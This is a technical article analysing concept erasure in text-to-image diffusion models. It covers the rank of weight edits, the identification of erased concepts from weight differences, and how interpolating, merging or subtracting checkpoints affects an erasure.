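ΔW = (v* − W0 e) eᵀ

The edited matrix redirects e completely to v*, since We e = e + (v* − e) = v*. The norm of ΔW is 1 × 1 = 1, and the norm of the identity matrix is √768, or about 27.7. The relative change is therefore 1/27.7, or about 3.6%.

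The same edit is as large as the matrix itself when measured by the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix stretches any vector of length 1. This norm is 1 for both the identity and ΔW, a ratio of 100%. The Frobenius norm gives the small figure because it covers all 768 input directions, and the edit changes only one of them. The output for a vector perpendicular to e stays the same, while a vector of the same length as e and with a cosine of 0.5 to it moves half as far as e does.

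### What the preserved concepts do to the edit

Other concepts do overlap with the target, and N corrects for this. As a two-dimensional example, let the target have the embedding e = (1, 0) and a preserved concept have the embedding p = (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. The minimal edit would move p 60% as far as it moves e. With N in the formula, the row eᵀ N⁻¹ is (1, −0.75). Its product with e is 1 and its product with p is 0, so the edit moves the target all the way and leaves the preserved concept where it was. The row's length increases from 1 to 1.25, which makes the weight change 25% larger.

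Adding a second preserved concept at (0.6, −0.8) changes the row to (0.58, 0). The target now moves only 58% of the way to its anchor, and both preserved concepts move by 35% of that full distance. A row with two entries cannot meet all three constraints, so the least-squares solution leaves some error in each.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* proves a general version of this result. If a preserved concept overlaps with the target by at least a factor λ, measured in the geometry that N defines, the edit moves it at least λ times as far as the target. In the second example, λ is 0.6 and the target moves 58%, which gives the 35% found above. Every concept that moves does so along the same output direction, v* − W0 e. If the theory holds, the damage to neighbouring concepts in a single-target UCE edit should therefore look like a drift in the direction from the target to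 the anchor.

### Formulas and add-ons with other ranks

A weight change can have an explicit formula without being low-rank. The rotation method of Sun and colleagues multiplies the whole matrix W0 by an orthogonal matrix Q. The change is therefore (Q − I) W0, where I is the identity matrix, and nothing in that expression limits the rank. A change to only a few weights can also have high rank. For example, a 768 × 768 diagonal matrix has at most 768 non-zero entries out of 589,824 but can still have full rank. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a work on repairing fine-tuned models, warns against treating sparsity as evidence of low rank, and the warning applies to ConceptPrune, which zeroes scattered entries.

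When an erasure is trained as a LoRA, the weight change BA has rank at most r, which the trainer chooses. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rank 5. The method groups targets under a parent concept, such as jay, macaw and bald eagle under "bird", and trains one LoRA per group on W_K and W_V. It then fits a single matrix that acts like each LoRA on its own targets and like the original matrix on general concepts. This is a least-squares problem like UCE's, and the same algebra shows that if it is solved exactly, the combined change has rank at most five times the number of groups.

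In some variants of LoRA, r does not bound the rank of ΔW. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes one such variant, DoRA, which learns a magnitude for each column of the matrix as well as the low-rank product. Rescaling 768 columns by 768 different factors can change the matrix in every direction.

### When training changes whole matrices

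ESD, and Concept Ablation when it tunes full matrices, have no such bound. There is still some structure. For a layer that computes o = W h, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂o) hᵀ

As Tu and colleagues point out, each input h contributes a rank-one piece to the weight change, and that piece responds to h itself. Over many steps and inputs, these pieces can add up to a full-rank matrix.

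The inputs to W_K and W_V are the token vectors of the prompt. ESD trains only on the target's prompt, which Stable Diffusion's text encoder pads to 77 positions. Under plain gradient descent, these two matrices could change only along those 77 vectors, so the rank of the change could not exceed 77. Neither limit is guaranteed under the Adam optimiser, which divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's own running scale and can therefore raise the rank. It is still reasonable to expect the change in the two matrices to be concentrated in those 77 directions. This expectation does not extend to the layers that process the image, because they receive different inputs at every step.

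The claim that ESD's weight change has low rank is unproven. Measuring the singular values of the change would settle it, but nobody seems to have published them for an erasure by full fine-tuning.

Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is the nearest substitute, and it is mixed. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) collects several earlier results. Ryu and colleagues found in 2023 that the singular values of an update were more concentrated than those of random noise. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that a fully fine-tuned matrix had a spectrum much like that of the pretrained matrix with Gaussian noise added. Work on compressing updates found that their spectra have long tails and that cutting off the tail does harm. Another compression method, BitDelta, keeps only the sign of each entry and one scale per matrix and loses little. A matrix of signs usually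 has high rank, so an update can be simple without having low rank.

Measuring how concentrated a weight change is requires a random baseline. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the top tenth of the singular values carries about 31% of the squared norm, so finding the same share in an edited checkpoint's weight change would not show that the change is concentrated.

The change that a task needs can differ from the change that training makes. *Spectral Unforgetting* cites an experiment in which training about 200 numbers, projected at random into the full space of weights, recovered 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase-recognition test. The paper notes that this result concerns the optimisation problem, not the change that full fine-tuning produces. It also cites a finding that full fine-tuning produces changes of higher effective rank than LoRA does.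 The paper's division of the change into a low-rank signal and random noise is a modelling assumption.

*SVDiff* (2023) supports the same distinction for image generators. It teaches a model new subjects by shifting the singular values of the weight matrices. When the shift was limited to rank one, the model could still reproduce the training subject but tended to lose detail when prompted for something new. One direction per matrix can therefore be enough for a basic result, though this doesn't show how many directions ESD uses.

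### Choosing directions that spare other concepts

UCE trades erasure against preservation, as the example with three embeddings showed. Null-space methods avoid this tradeoff by making ΔW respond only to input directions in the null space of the retained embeddings, meaning those perpendicular to all of them. Then ΔW p = 0 for each retained embedding p, so the edited matrix produces the same output for p as the original.

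SPEED, the method of Li and colleagues, builds a projection P that removes everything outside the null space and applies the change as ΔW P. Their explicit solution still contains one column per target, so the rank remains at most the number of targets. *Double Projections* reaches a similar edit by another route. For one target, let x be the part of e that is perpendicular to all the retained embeddings. The change is then

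ΔW = W0 (a − e) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

If x is not zero, the target's output equals its anchor's output, because xᵀe = ‖x‖². In the two-dimensional case with one preserved concept, this formula gives the same row as UCE, (1, −0.75).

The norm of this edit is ‖W0 (a − e)‖ / ‖x‖, so an edit that preserves the retained concepts can move the weights further from the original than one that doesn't. Suppose that in the 768-dimensional example the projection of e onto the span of the retained concepts has 80% of e's length. By Pythagoras, x has length 0.6, and the relative change rises from 3.6% to 6.0%. If e lies entirely in that span, x is zero and no edit of this kind exists.

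The second "projection" in the name is an optional step to keep the numerator small. The method can project the target onto a set of safe concepts and use the result as the anchor, instead of using a fixed one. With more safe concepts, the anchor tends to lie closer to the target and the change gets smaller.

The null space shrinks as more concepts are retained. If the retained embeddings are independent, 700 of them leave 68 free directions out of 768, and 768 leave none. Li and colleagues say the usual workaround is to treat directions that the retained concepts use only weakly as free. The edit then disturbs the retained concepts a little, and more so as the list grows. Their own method improves the list by dropping concepts with a small prior shift, adding slight variations of the ones that remain, and holding fixed two inputs that every generation uses, the start-of-text token and the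 empty prompt.

They tested each part while erasing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score is for prompts that name him, and a lower score means less of his style. The original model scores 28.75. The FID column compares images in four other artists' styles before and after the edit. For UCE, it shows the average of the four published scores.

| Edit | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, four other styles |
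|---|---|---|
| UCE | 28.10 | 44.46 |
| Null-space constraint alone | 27.20 | 50.43 |
| With the two fixed inputs | 27.20 | 48.17 |
| With a filtered list as well | 26.68 | 38.02 |
| Full SPEED | 26.29 | 29.35 |

The bare null-space constraint disturbed the other styles more than UCE did. This may be partly because UCE barely erased Van Gogh here, but the theorem about exact preservation had little practical benefit until the preservation list was chosen well. Filtering the list also improved the erasure itself, perhaps because a shorter list leaves more directions in which to move the target.

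The guarantee covers only the vectors on the list. The text encoder gives "church" a different vector in each sentence and at each position, so the edit can still change the matrix's output for a prompt that contains a preserved concept.

Small errors also build up when edits are made one after another. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) starts from SPEED's approximate projection, applies it to the value matrix for one concept at a time, and analyses how noise in the updates accumulates. Rank does not show this accumulation, because ten successive single-target edits and one joint edit of ten targets both have a rank of at most ten.

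The same idea works with training, as in the remedy for related concepts that Lee and colleagues apply to each update. Tu and colleagues apply it to LoRA: they fix the input side of the add-on in advance, perpendicular to the embeddings of the parent concept, and train only the output side. "Bird" should then survive the removal of the macaw. Their ablation makes it possible to ask how much the choice of directions contributes:

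| Input side of the LoRA | Retained objects recognised | CLIP score, parent concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 56.50% | 25.19 |
| Starts perpendicular to the parent, then trained | 57.01% | 25.22 |
| Random and fixed | 59.87% | 26.08 |
| Perpendicular to the parent and fixed | 61.50% | 26.21 |

Most of the gain comes from fixing the input side, whichever directions are used, since random directions do nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. This is probably because random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given concept. Five of them capture on average 5/768 of a vector's squared length, or about 8% of its length. The targets are also hard to reach along such directions, but the output side can grow to compensate, and Tu and colleagues report strong erasure in all four versions.

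### Updates that share an anchor

Lee and colleagues erased different targets with Concept Ablation and compared the resulting weight updates as a whole. When two targets had the same anchor, their updates were highly correlated. Lee and colleagues conclude that the anchor drives the update more than the target does, and that in this kind of unlearning the model is really relearning the anchor in the target's place. They suggest that a shared anchor may keep the changes for many targets in one part of the model, whereas separate anchors may spread them out.

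*SVDiff* found a comparable pattern in models that learn new subjects, where the weight shifts for two sculptures, or for two plush toys, were relatively similar. If the update reflects what the model learns to draw, two erasures that both teach it to draw "painting" should produce similar updates.

Part of the correlation may simply come from overlap in the training data. Concept Ablation's training images come from anchor prompts, so two runs with the same anchor train on similar images, and their gradients would have much in common whatever the target. An experiment with a shared anchor but separate sets of images could distinguish between the two explanations.

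### Reading the targets from the weight difference

Deng and colleagues showed with TRACER that one can usually tell from Δ which concept a developer erased, without generating any images, so Δ must depend on more than the anchor.

TRACER combines the changed matrices, discarding their output side but keeping the input directions and their strengths. It represents each word in a candidate vocabulary as the changed layers would receive it, reduces the influence of what all words have in common, and looks for the word that accounts for most of the change. It then repeats the search on whatever change remains unexplained. It estimates the number of erased concepts as the number of words found before no remaining word stands out. TRACER can be used without knowing the developer's erasure method.

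Deng and colleagues counted a checkpoint as a success only if TRACER returned every erased concept and no others. For objects, the standard vocabulary was the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The averages for some methods were as follows.

| Method and model | Objects erased together | Exact set, objects | Exact set, art styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 to 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
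| UCE, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 to 20 | 100% | 100% |
| ConceptPrune, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 to 10 | 98.5% | 100% |
| SPEED, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
| UCE, Stable Diffusion 3 | 1 to 5 | 98.0% | 100% |
| EraseAnything, FLUX.1 | 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |

All the other image methods averaged 100%. The averages on two video generators were between 95% and 100%. The rows are not strictly comparable, because Deng and colleagues tested each method only up to the number of concepts it could erase without damaging the model. The lowest single result for images was 92%, for ESD with ten styles erased together.

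These figures may be off by a few percentage points. For ConceptPrune with five objects, Deng and colleagues report that TRACER found the exact set in 100% of checkpoints but the right number of concepts in only 98%. Both figures can't describe the same checkpoints, because an exact set always has the right number of concepts. For ESD with five objects, they report 94% in one place and 100% in another. Different samples of checkpoints would explain both discrepancies. TRACER's accuracy seems to be well over 90%, but the figures don't seem reliable enough to distinguish 98% from 100%.

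Observing the model's behavior is a much weaker way to find the targets. Deng and colleagues tried two such approaches on the same checkpoints. One generates images for every candidate word with both models and looks for words whose images have lost the concept. The other adapts a membership inference attack, which tests whether a model saw a given image in training, and looks for concepts whose prediction errors have changed. All three approaches received the true number of erased objects. Partial success counted this time, so the figures give the share of erased objects that each approach found.

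| Erasure | Objects erased | Comparing images | Membership inference | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1 | 82.0% | 42.0% | 100% |
| ESD | 5 | 16.2% | 4.8% | 100% |
| UCE | 1 | 92.0% | 60.0% | 100% |
| UCE | 5 | 36.6% | 14.0% | 100% |
| SPEED | 1 | 76.0% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPEED | 5 | 38.8% | 42.4% | 100% |

Collateral damage probably explains why behavioural approaches identify erased concepts less reliably than the weight difference does. After five erasures, many untargeted objects also look different, and a damaged related concept is hard to distinguish from a target using the model's outputs alone. Behavioural approaches do worst on ESD, which has no term that protects other concepts, but its targets can still be identified from the weight difference.

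In ablations with five objects erased, TRACER still found 84.0% of ESD's targets and 94.8% of UCE's when it used only the most informative matrix from each group of layers with the same input. Without the step that reduces the influence of what words have in common, it found 76.8% of ESD's targets and 92.4% of UCE's.

TRACER's success on ESD shows that the input directions of ESD's weight change, for which there is no formula, identify the target. But none of this measures the rank of the change. Deng and colleagues publish no spectra, and TRACER could succeed on ESD even if the change had full rank, as long as the target's direction stood out from the rest.

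TRACER needs the original weights because it works entirely from the difference between the two checkpoints. It also needs a vocabulary that contains the erased concepts, although an extension can assemble short phrases from single words. Its rule for counting concepts always returns at least one. The published tests use checkpoints with at least one erased concept, so they don't show whether TRACER could recognise a model with no erased concepts.

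### How the two findings fit together

Lee and colleagues found that the anchor shapes the update, and Deng and colleagues found that the update identifies the target. The closed-form edit shows how both can be true. Write the change for one target as a column times a row:

ΔW = r qᵀ, with r = W0 (a − e) and qᵀ = eᵀ N⁻¹

The row q comes from the target, adjusted for the other concepts in N, and the anchor does not appear in it. The column r depends on the anchor and the target together. TRACER discards the output side, which is where the anchor acts, and reads only q. A correlation between two whole updates depends on both sides, because the cosine between two rank-one changes is a product:

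cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(q₁, q₂)

This example uses the minimal edit, with q = e and W0 the identity, and assumes that any two different embeddings have a cosine of 0.8. Two targets with the same anchor have columns a − e₁ and a − e₂, whose cosine is 0.5 because both contain a. Multiplying this by the cosine of the target embeddings gives the cosine of the two updates, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With two different anchors, the columns are perpendicular and the cosine of the updates is 0. A shared anchor therefore makes the updates alike, but only because the target embeddings already resemble each other; if they were perpendicular, the cosine of the updates would be 0 even with a shared anchor.

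Real text embeddings have a lot in common, so TRACER has to reduce the shared part before it can tell words apart. Two updates can therefore be strongly correlated and still differ in a smaller part that reveals their targets. It is fair to say that the anchor matters more than the target for the update as a whole, but that would be wrong about its input side.

This account is exact only for the closed-form edit. Concept Ablation trains through the whole network, and the toy calculation gives a cosine of at most 0.5 for a shared anchor. The high correlations that Lee and colleagues saw therefore probably have other causes as well, such as the shared training images. ESD has no anchor, and its output directions come from the reversed guidance. Nobody seems to have tested the account directly by erasing several objects towards a single anchor with Concept Ablation, measuring the correlation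 between the updates, and checking whether TRACER can still tell the objects apart.

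## Interpolating and merging erased and original weights

An erased checkpoint and its original have the same layout, so a user can mix them weight by weight. Every such mixture lies on the straight line between the two:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ0 + α θe = θ0 + αΔ

The interpolation coefficient α is the position on the line. The mixture equals the original at α = 0 and the erased model at α = 1, and averaging the two checkpoints gives α = 0.5. Subtracting a fraction β of the weight difference from the erased model gives

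θe − βΔ = θ0 + (1 − β)Δ

which is the point α = 1 − β. Interpolating, averaging and partly subtracting the difference are therefore one operation under three names. Removing 30% of Δ, for example, produces the same weights as mixing 30% of the original with 70% of the erased model. For an erasure trained as a LoRA, turning the strength of the add-on down to 70% does the same thing.

Distance from the original grows in proportion to α along this line, so at α = 0.7 the drift and the relative change of every matrix are 70% of their values in the erased model. For some methods, the edit also scales with α. An interpolated UCE matrix maps the target's embedding to 1 − α times its old output plus α times its new one. In an interpolated ConceptPrune model, the pruned weights are 1 − α times their original values. The rotations in Sun and colleagues' method don't scale this way, because the average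 of a matrix and its rotated copy is no longer a rotated copy. If every column turned by 10 degrees, the average would have a norm 0.4% smaller than the original's.

### Where the concept disappears

Lee and colleagues interpolated between a pre-trained generator and its erased counterpart at increasing values of α, generated images of the target concept, and used a classifier to detect it. The images looked the same as the original model's over a wide range of α, and the classifier's accuracy on the target stayed near 100% over most of the line between the two models. The target then abruptly vanished and accuracy fell to 0%, at a threshold that differed between concepts.

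They show the experiment's thresholds in graphs, but in the text they do not give the values or name the concepts, the erasure method or the classifier. Most of their other experiments use Concept Ablation on the UnlearnCanvas version of Stable Diffusion, with that benchmark's style and object classifiers, so this one probably does too.

Those experiments use 40 images, five for each of eight objects, to test whether a style is gone. If the images lost the style at very different values of α, the accuracy would fall gradually. A steep drop means that images of different objects, from different random seeds, lose the style at nearly the same α. The threshold therefore seems to depend on the concept and the edit, and hardly at all on the particular image.

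However, the classifier may exaggerate the jump because it returns a single label, which could switch in one step even if the style faded slowly. The sample images suggest otherwise, since they look unchanged up to the threshold. A graded measure, such as the probability the classifier assigns to the target, would be better evidence.

If accuracy stays high over most of the line from the original weights to the erased weights, the typical threshold is above 0.5. A model that averages the two equally would still generate the target in nearly every image.

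A threshold also depends on where the erasure training ended. Suppose a concept disappears once the weights have moved a distance of 1 along Δ. If training stops at a distance of 1.1, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If training continues in the same direction to a distance of 4, the threshold is 0.25. Thresholds from methods that move the weights by different amounts are therefore hard to compare without multiplying each one by the corresponding drift. Stopping as soon as the target disappears, as Lee and colleagues do in some of their runs, should produce high thresholds. An erasure that moves the weights no further than necessary stays closer to the original but is also the easiest to dilute.

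Lee and colleagues also report sharp transitions in the retention measures but do not explain them. Perhaps the concepts damaged by the erasure fail at their own thresholds, while those the erased model still generates correctly never change along the interpolation line.

The abrupt threshold may not hold for every method. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tracks the images that models produce for the target's name at successive stages of erasure. For Van Gogh's style, these images change differently across types of method. However, the weights at these stages of training need not lie on the straight line between the original and erased checkpoints, so this result may not conflict with the interpolation experiment.

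Language models show a similar threshold. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) interpolated between original language models and versions that had unlearned a set of news articles or books. The mixtures behaved like the original for much of the path to the unlearned version, and strong forgetting appeared only late. The models' ability to reproduce the texts word for word declined earlier on the path than their ability to answer questions about the content. An image model might likewise have different thresholds for a style classifier and for another test of the same style.

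### How a gradual change can have a sudden effect

A toy example illustrates how weights that change evenly could produce images that change all at once. Lee and colleagues do not give this explanation.

In the earlier example of a complete redirection, the original output for "Van Gogh" and the anchor's output both have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, so the distance between them is also 1. The interpolated matrix sends "Van Gogh" to a point at distance α from the original output and 1 − α from the anchor's, which is closer to the original output when α is below 0.5.

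Next, suppose that the sampler amplifies whichever style is stronger. At each denoising step, the network receives a half-finished picture. If the picture already has swirling brushstrokes, the next prediction will probably add more. The picture's leaning is the difference between the two distances, 1 − 2α, which is positive when the blend favours Van Gogh. Each step doubles the leaning, up to a limit of 1 for a full Van Gogh and −1 for a plain painting.

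| α | Angle from the original output | Initial leaning | Leaning after four steps | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14° | 0.5 | 1 | Van Gogh |
| 0.45 | 27° | 0.1 | 1 | Van Gogh |
| 0.55 | 33° | −0.1 | −1 | Plain painting |
| 0.75 | 46° | −0.5 | −1 | Plain painting |

As α increases from 0.25 to 0.45, the output turns by about 13 degrees but the final picture stays the same, whereas the picture changes completely between 0.45 and 0.55, where the output turns by less than 7 degrees.

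The switch can happen before or after the halfway point. If the network can draw the style from a faint cue, it might not switch until the output has turned by 45 degrees, at α = 0.73. If it needs a strong cue, it might switch at 15 degrees, at α = 0.27. Such differences would give each concept its own threshold. A real model also has other sources of abrupt change, since α alters many layers at once and attention depends on the exponentials of its match scores.

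### Loss barriers and mode connectivity

A mixture of two models is useful only if it still works on everything else. Two models θ_A and θ_B are linearly mode-connected if the loss L stays low on the whole straight line between them. As a formal condition, for every α from 0 to 1,

L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) ≤ (1 − α) L(θ_A) + α L(θ_B)

A loss barrier is a rise in the loss along the path. Cheng and Amiri measure it as the highest loss on the path minus the loss at the worse end. This measure is more lenient than the inequality. If the losses are 0.10 and 0.20 at the ends and 0.18 at the midpoint, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the 0.15 that the inequality allows. But the barrier is zero as long as no mixture has a loss above 0.20.

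Whether a barrier exists depends largely on the models' training history. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that a low-loss straight line can join models that branched from the same early checkpoint, whereas the midpoint between independently trained models often has a severe barrier. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) tested 50 independently trained transformers that solve the same number theory problem, each with about 99% accuracy, at 21 points on the line between every pair. Each pair's worst mixture fell 18 to 89 percentage points short of perfect accuracy, with an average shortfall of 56 points. None of the 1,225 pairs was linearly connected. Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them weight by weight then mixes units that have different functions.

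Erasure usually starts from θ0, so the erased model shares all of the original model's training. Lee and colleagues' bound on retention loss also applies at every point on the line between the original and erased weights, with the drift multiplied by α, so the bound is lower for the mixtures than for the erased model. The mixtures should therefore handle the retained concepts about as well as the erased model, provided the curvature stays low along the line.

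For unlearning, low loss on the retained concepts is not enough. A merged model that had regained Van Gogh's style would have a low loss on every kind of image, and the ordinary condition would count this as a success. Cheng and Amiri therefore impose two conditions on the path between two unlearned models θ_A and θ_B. For each mixture θ(t), with t running from 0 to 1,

L_retain(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t) L_retain(θ_A) + t L_retain(θ_B)

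L_forget(θ(t)) ≥ (1 − t) L_forget(θ_A) + t L_forget(θ_B)

Here L_retain is the loss on the data to keep, and L_forget is the loss on the data to forget. A barrier in the forget loss is a sudden drop, because a drop means the knowledge has come back. One of the paper's classification experiments shows why both conditions matter. Along the straight line between two unlearned models, accuracy on the forget data hardly varied but accuracy on the retained data fell sharply in the middle, so checking only the forget data would have missed the damage.

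The same conditions help describe the line from an original image model to its erased version, although Cheng and Amiri did not define them for that case. At the midpoint, the second condition would require the target's loss to have risen by at least half of its full increase. If classifier accuracy for the target is still near 100% there, the loss has probably risen much less than that. The line can therefore be smooth for retained concepts and still have a large barrier for the erased one.

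Their experiments on pairs of unlearned models used language models and classifiers, not image generators. They found smooth paths in many cases, especially between models that differed only in the random seed. Barriers were also lower for larger models and larger sets of data to forget. The table below gives the highest barrier in the forgetting scores for language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights.

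| Share of data to forget | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.1 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Cheng and Amiri note that the smoother paths came with poorer unlearning, so the trend is less encouraging than it looks. If neither endpoint model has forgotten much, the models between them have little forgetting to lose. A low barrier is therefore good news only if both endpoints have passed an erasure test.

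The unlearning procedure also affects the path. The highest barrier averaged 3.0 when two models differed only in their random seed, 8.8 when one of the two used curriculum learning (training on examples in order of difficulty), and 8.1 when the two used different kinds of optimiser. A common starting checkpoint therefore does not guarantee a smooth path between two unlearned models. Even on fairly smooth paths, some properties varied widely. For one method, a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100 while the scores for forgetting and retention stayed about the same.

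### Merging with a model that still draws the concept

Users of open image models merge checkpoints to combine their strengths, and researchers continue to develop tools for this. *OptIMerge* (2026) treats merging diffusion models as an optimisation problem, and *DiffGraph* (2026) uses automated agents to merge publicly available text-to-image models.

Suppose that someone merges an erased checkpoint with a derivative of the original that another user trained to draw watercolours. Write the derivative as θ0 + D, where D is its own weight difference. The equal average is

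½(θ0 + Δ) + ½(θ0 + D) = θ0 + ½Δ + ½D

Averaging halves the erasure along with the watercolour training. If D has no effect on the target, the target behaves as it would at α = 0.5, and a concept with a higher threshold comes back. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the person merging the files may not know that one of them has a concept erased. The share of Δ that survives depends on how many parents have it and on their weights in the mixture:

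| Merge | Share of Δ that remains |
|---|---|
| Erased model and original, equally | 50% |
| Erased model and one derivative of the original, equally | 50% |
| Erased model and three derivatives of the original, equally | 25% |
| 80% erased model, 20% derivative of the original | 80% |
| Erased model and a derivative of the erased model, equally | 100% |

In the last row, all of Δ remains because a derivative of the erased model inherits it, at least if further training does not undo the erasure. The table shows only how much of the weight change remains. A derivative trained on impressionist paintings might strengthen Van Gogh's style and raise the threshold, and one trained on photographs might weaken the style.

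People also deliberately merge a fine-tuned model with its original. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this as a common way to recover general skills that fine-tuning has damaged, such as a language model's ability to follow instructions after training on bioacoustic tasks. Someone whose erased checkpoint has become worse at neighbouring styles has a similar reason to try it. However, merging works by shrinking Δ, so it weakens the erasure by the same factor. A sharp threshold makes a compromise possible. With a threshold of 0.7, a mixture at α = 0.8 would keep the concept erased and reduce the drift by a fifth, though the retained concepts might not recover much from so small a change.

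Nobody seems to have published a direct test of merging an erased model with a derivative of the original that can still generate the concept. The interpolation experiment covers only merging with the original.

The nearest evidence comes from language models. According to *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025), merging tends to preserve knowledge that all the merged models share, while knowledge that only one model has suffers interference. The paper describes earlier experiments in which researchers taught individual language models associations between unrelated words, then used merging to make them forget those associations. When an erased image model is merged with an unerased one, only one parent has the erasure, so one would expect the merge to weaken it. The analogy is loose, because learning a new association adds an ability, while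 erasure removes one.

### Merging several erased models

Lee and colleagues used merging to handle erasure requests that arrive over time. They erased each concept separately, always starting from θ0, and then combined the resulting models. They describe this as the first study of merging for unlearning in text-to-image generation. Six separate erasures with Concept Ablation would need roughly 1,800 to 2,400 steps, compared with 5,600 for repeating a joint erasure after every request. But the developer has to keep each weight change for later merges.

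Their reason for expecting it to work is the geometry described above. The separately erased models all start from one checkpoint and stay close to it, so mixtures of them should have a low retention loss. But dilution is a problem here as well. The plain average of n models with changes Δ₁ to Δ_n is

θ0 + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n)/n

If the weight changes have nothing in common, averaging n erased models leaves each erasure at 1/n of its strength, which is 17% for six concepts and 8% for twelve. Each erasure has to stay above its own threshold strength to work, so the one with the highest threshold fails first, even if the other concepts remain erased.

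Changes that overlap lose less. If every pair of changes has the same length and a cosine of ρ, the average keeps

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

of each change, measured along that change's own direction. For six models this is 17% at ρ = 0, 50% at ρ = 0.4 and 83% at ρ = 0.8. A shared anchor makes the updates of Concept Ablation more alike, so erasing every style towards "painting" may help the erasures survive averaging. The part that the updates share might do little to erase any particular target, though, in which case this calculation would be too optimistic.

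TIES-merging, the method Lee and colleagues chose, first trims each model by keeping the largest weight changes and resetting all other weights to their original values. It then averages the trimmed models. Trimming also removes part of each erasure. If the changes were normally distributed, the largest 20% would account for about 65% of the squared norm.

Much then depends on how the average treats a weight that only one model has changed. The original TIES method averages only over the models that still have a change at that weight and agree on its sign. Consider two models and three weights:

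| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that erases Van Gogh | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Change that erases "Cartoon" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Van Gogh, trimmed to two weights | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Cartoon", trimmed to two weights | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Plain average of the trimmed changes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average over models with a change | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The plain average halves the changes that belong to only one concept, while the selective average keeps them whole. Lee and colleagues describe the last step only as averaging, and they say that the merged change is a combination of the trimmed changes as whole vectors. In this example, that is true of the plain average but not of the selective one, because no combination of the two trimmed rows gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. It is therefore unclear how strongly each erasure survives in their merged models.

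Merging gave the best overall retention among the generic remedies they compared, ahead of penalizing the size of each update and training only selected weights. High retention alone is weak evidence for merging, because the unedited model retains everything. A better measure is the harmonic mean of erasure accuracy, retention accuracy for related concepts, and retention accuracy for unrelated concepts, which is low if any of the three is low. A model with 95% on both kinds of retention but only 5% on erasure would score about 14%.

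On this score, their remedies outperformed plain sequential erasure by a wider margin as requests accumulated. This suggests that the merged models kept at least some of their erasures, although plain sequential erasure had collapsed by then and was easy to beat. Adding their gradient projection, which keeps each update away from the embeddings of related concepts, to merging improved the results further. They also tested the combination with EraseDiff.

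Dilution should matter less when all the merged models have had the same concept erased. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges two complementary unlearned language models and reports a balance between forgetting and preserving other knowledge. Cheng and Amiri averaged five models on the path between two unlearned ones, including both endpoints. On a multiple-choice test of the knowledge to be forgotten, the averaged model scored 21.5%, and a model unlearned in the usual way scored 24.1%. Guessing among the four possible answers would give 25%, so averaging preserved the forgetting but probably did not strengthen it.

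Interpolating between two unlearned models does not always preserve the forgetting. In one experiment with random labelling, a method that trains a model on false answers, language models from the middle of the path reproduced slightly more of the forgotten text than the models at its ends, with the overlap score rising by 0.05. The risk could be greater for image models that lost Van Gogh's style through different methods. If UCE changed the cross-attention projections of one model and ConceptPrune changed the feed-forward layers of the other, their average would have half of each edit, which might not be enough to keep the style from coming back.

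## Subtracting the weight difference

Interpolation gives weights between two checkpoints, but the line through them extends past both. If moving one way from the original weights makes a model better at painting like Van Gogh, moving the opposite way may make it worse, and some researchers erase concepts this way. The same arithmetic can undo an erasure. This is trivial with both checkpoints, unless someone has trained the erased model further or wants only one of several erased concepts back.

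### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned models on a task and subtracted the original weights from the result:

τ = θ_ft − θ0

The weight difference τ is called a task vector. One can scale it by λ and add it to any model with the same architecture. To make a model worse at the task, one subtracts the scaled vector instead, which gives θ0 − λτ. This point is at coefficient −λ on the line through the original and fine-tuned models, on the opposite side of the original from the fine-tuned model.

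They tried this on CLIP models, which can classify images by matching them with text. They subtracted the task vector for each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that task and on ImageNet, which served as a control. The averages for the largest model were as follows.

| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% |
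| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent on the target task | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same magnitude as the task vector in every layer. Both edits lowered the model's ImageNet score by 2.6 points, but the task vector lowered scores on the target tasks by 46 points and the random vector by only 4. In the two smaller models, the ImageNet scores after the two edits were also within 0.6 points of each other. In these tests, it seems that the distance the weights moved determined how much general performance fell, and the direction determined which tasks the model got worse at.

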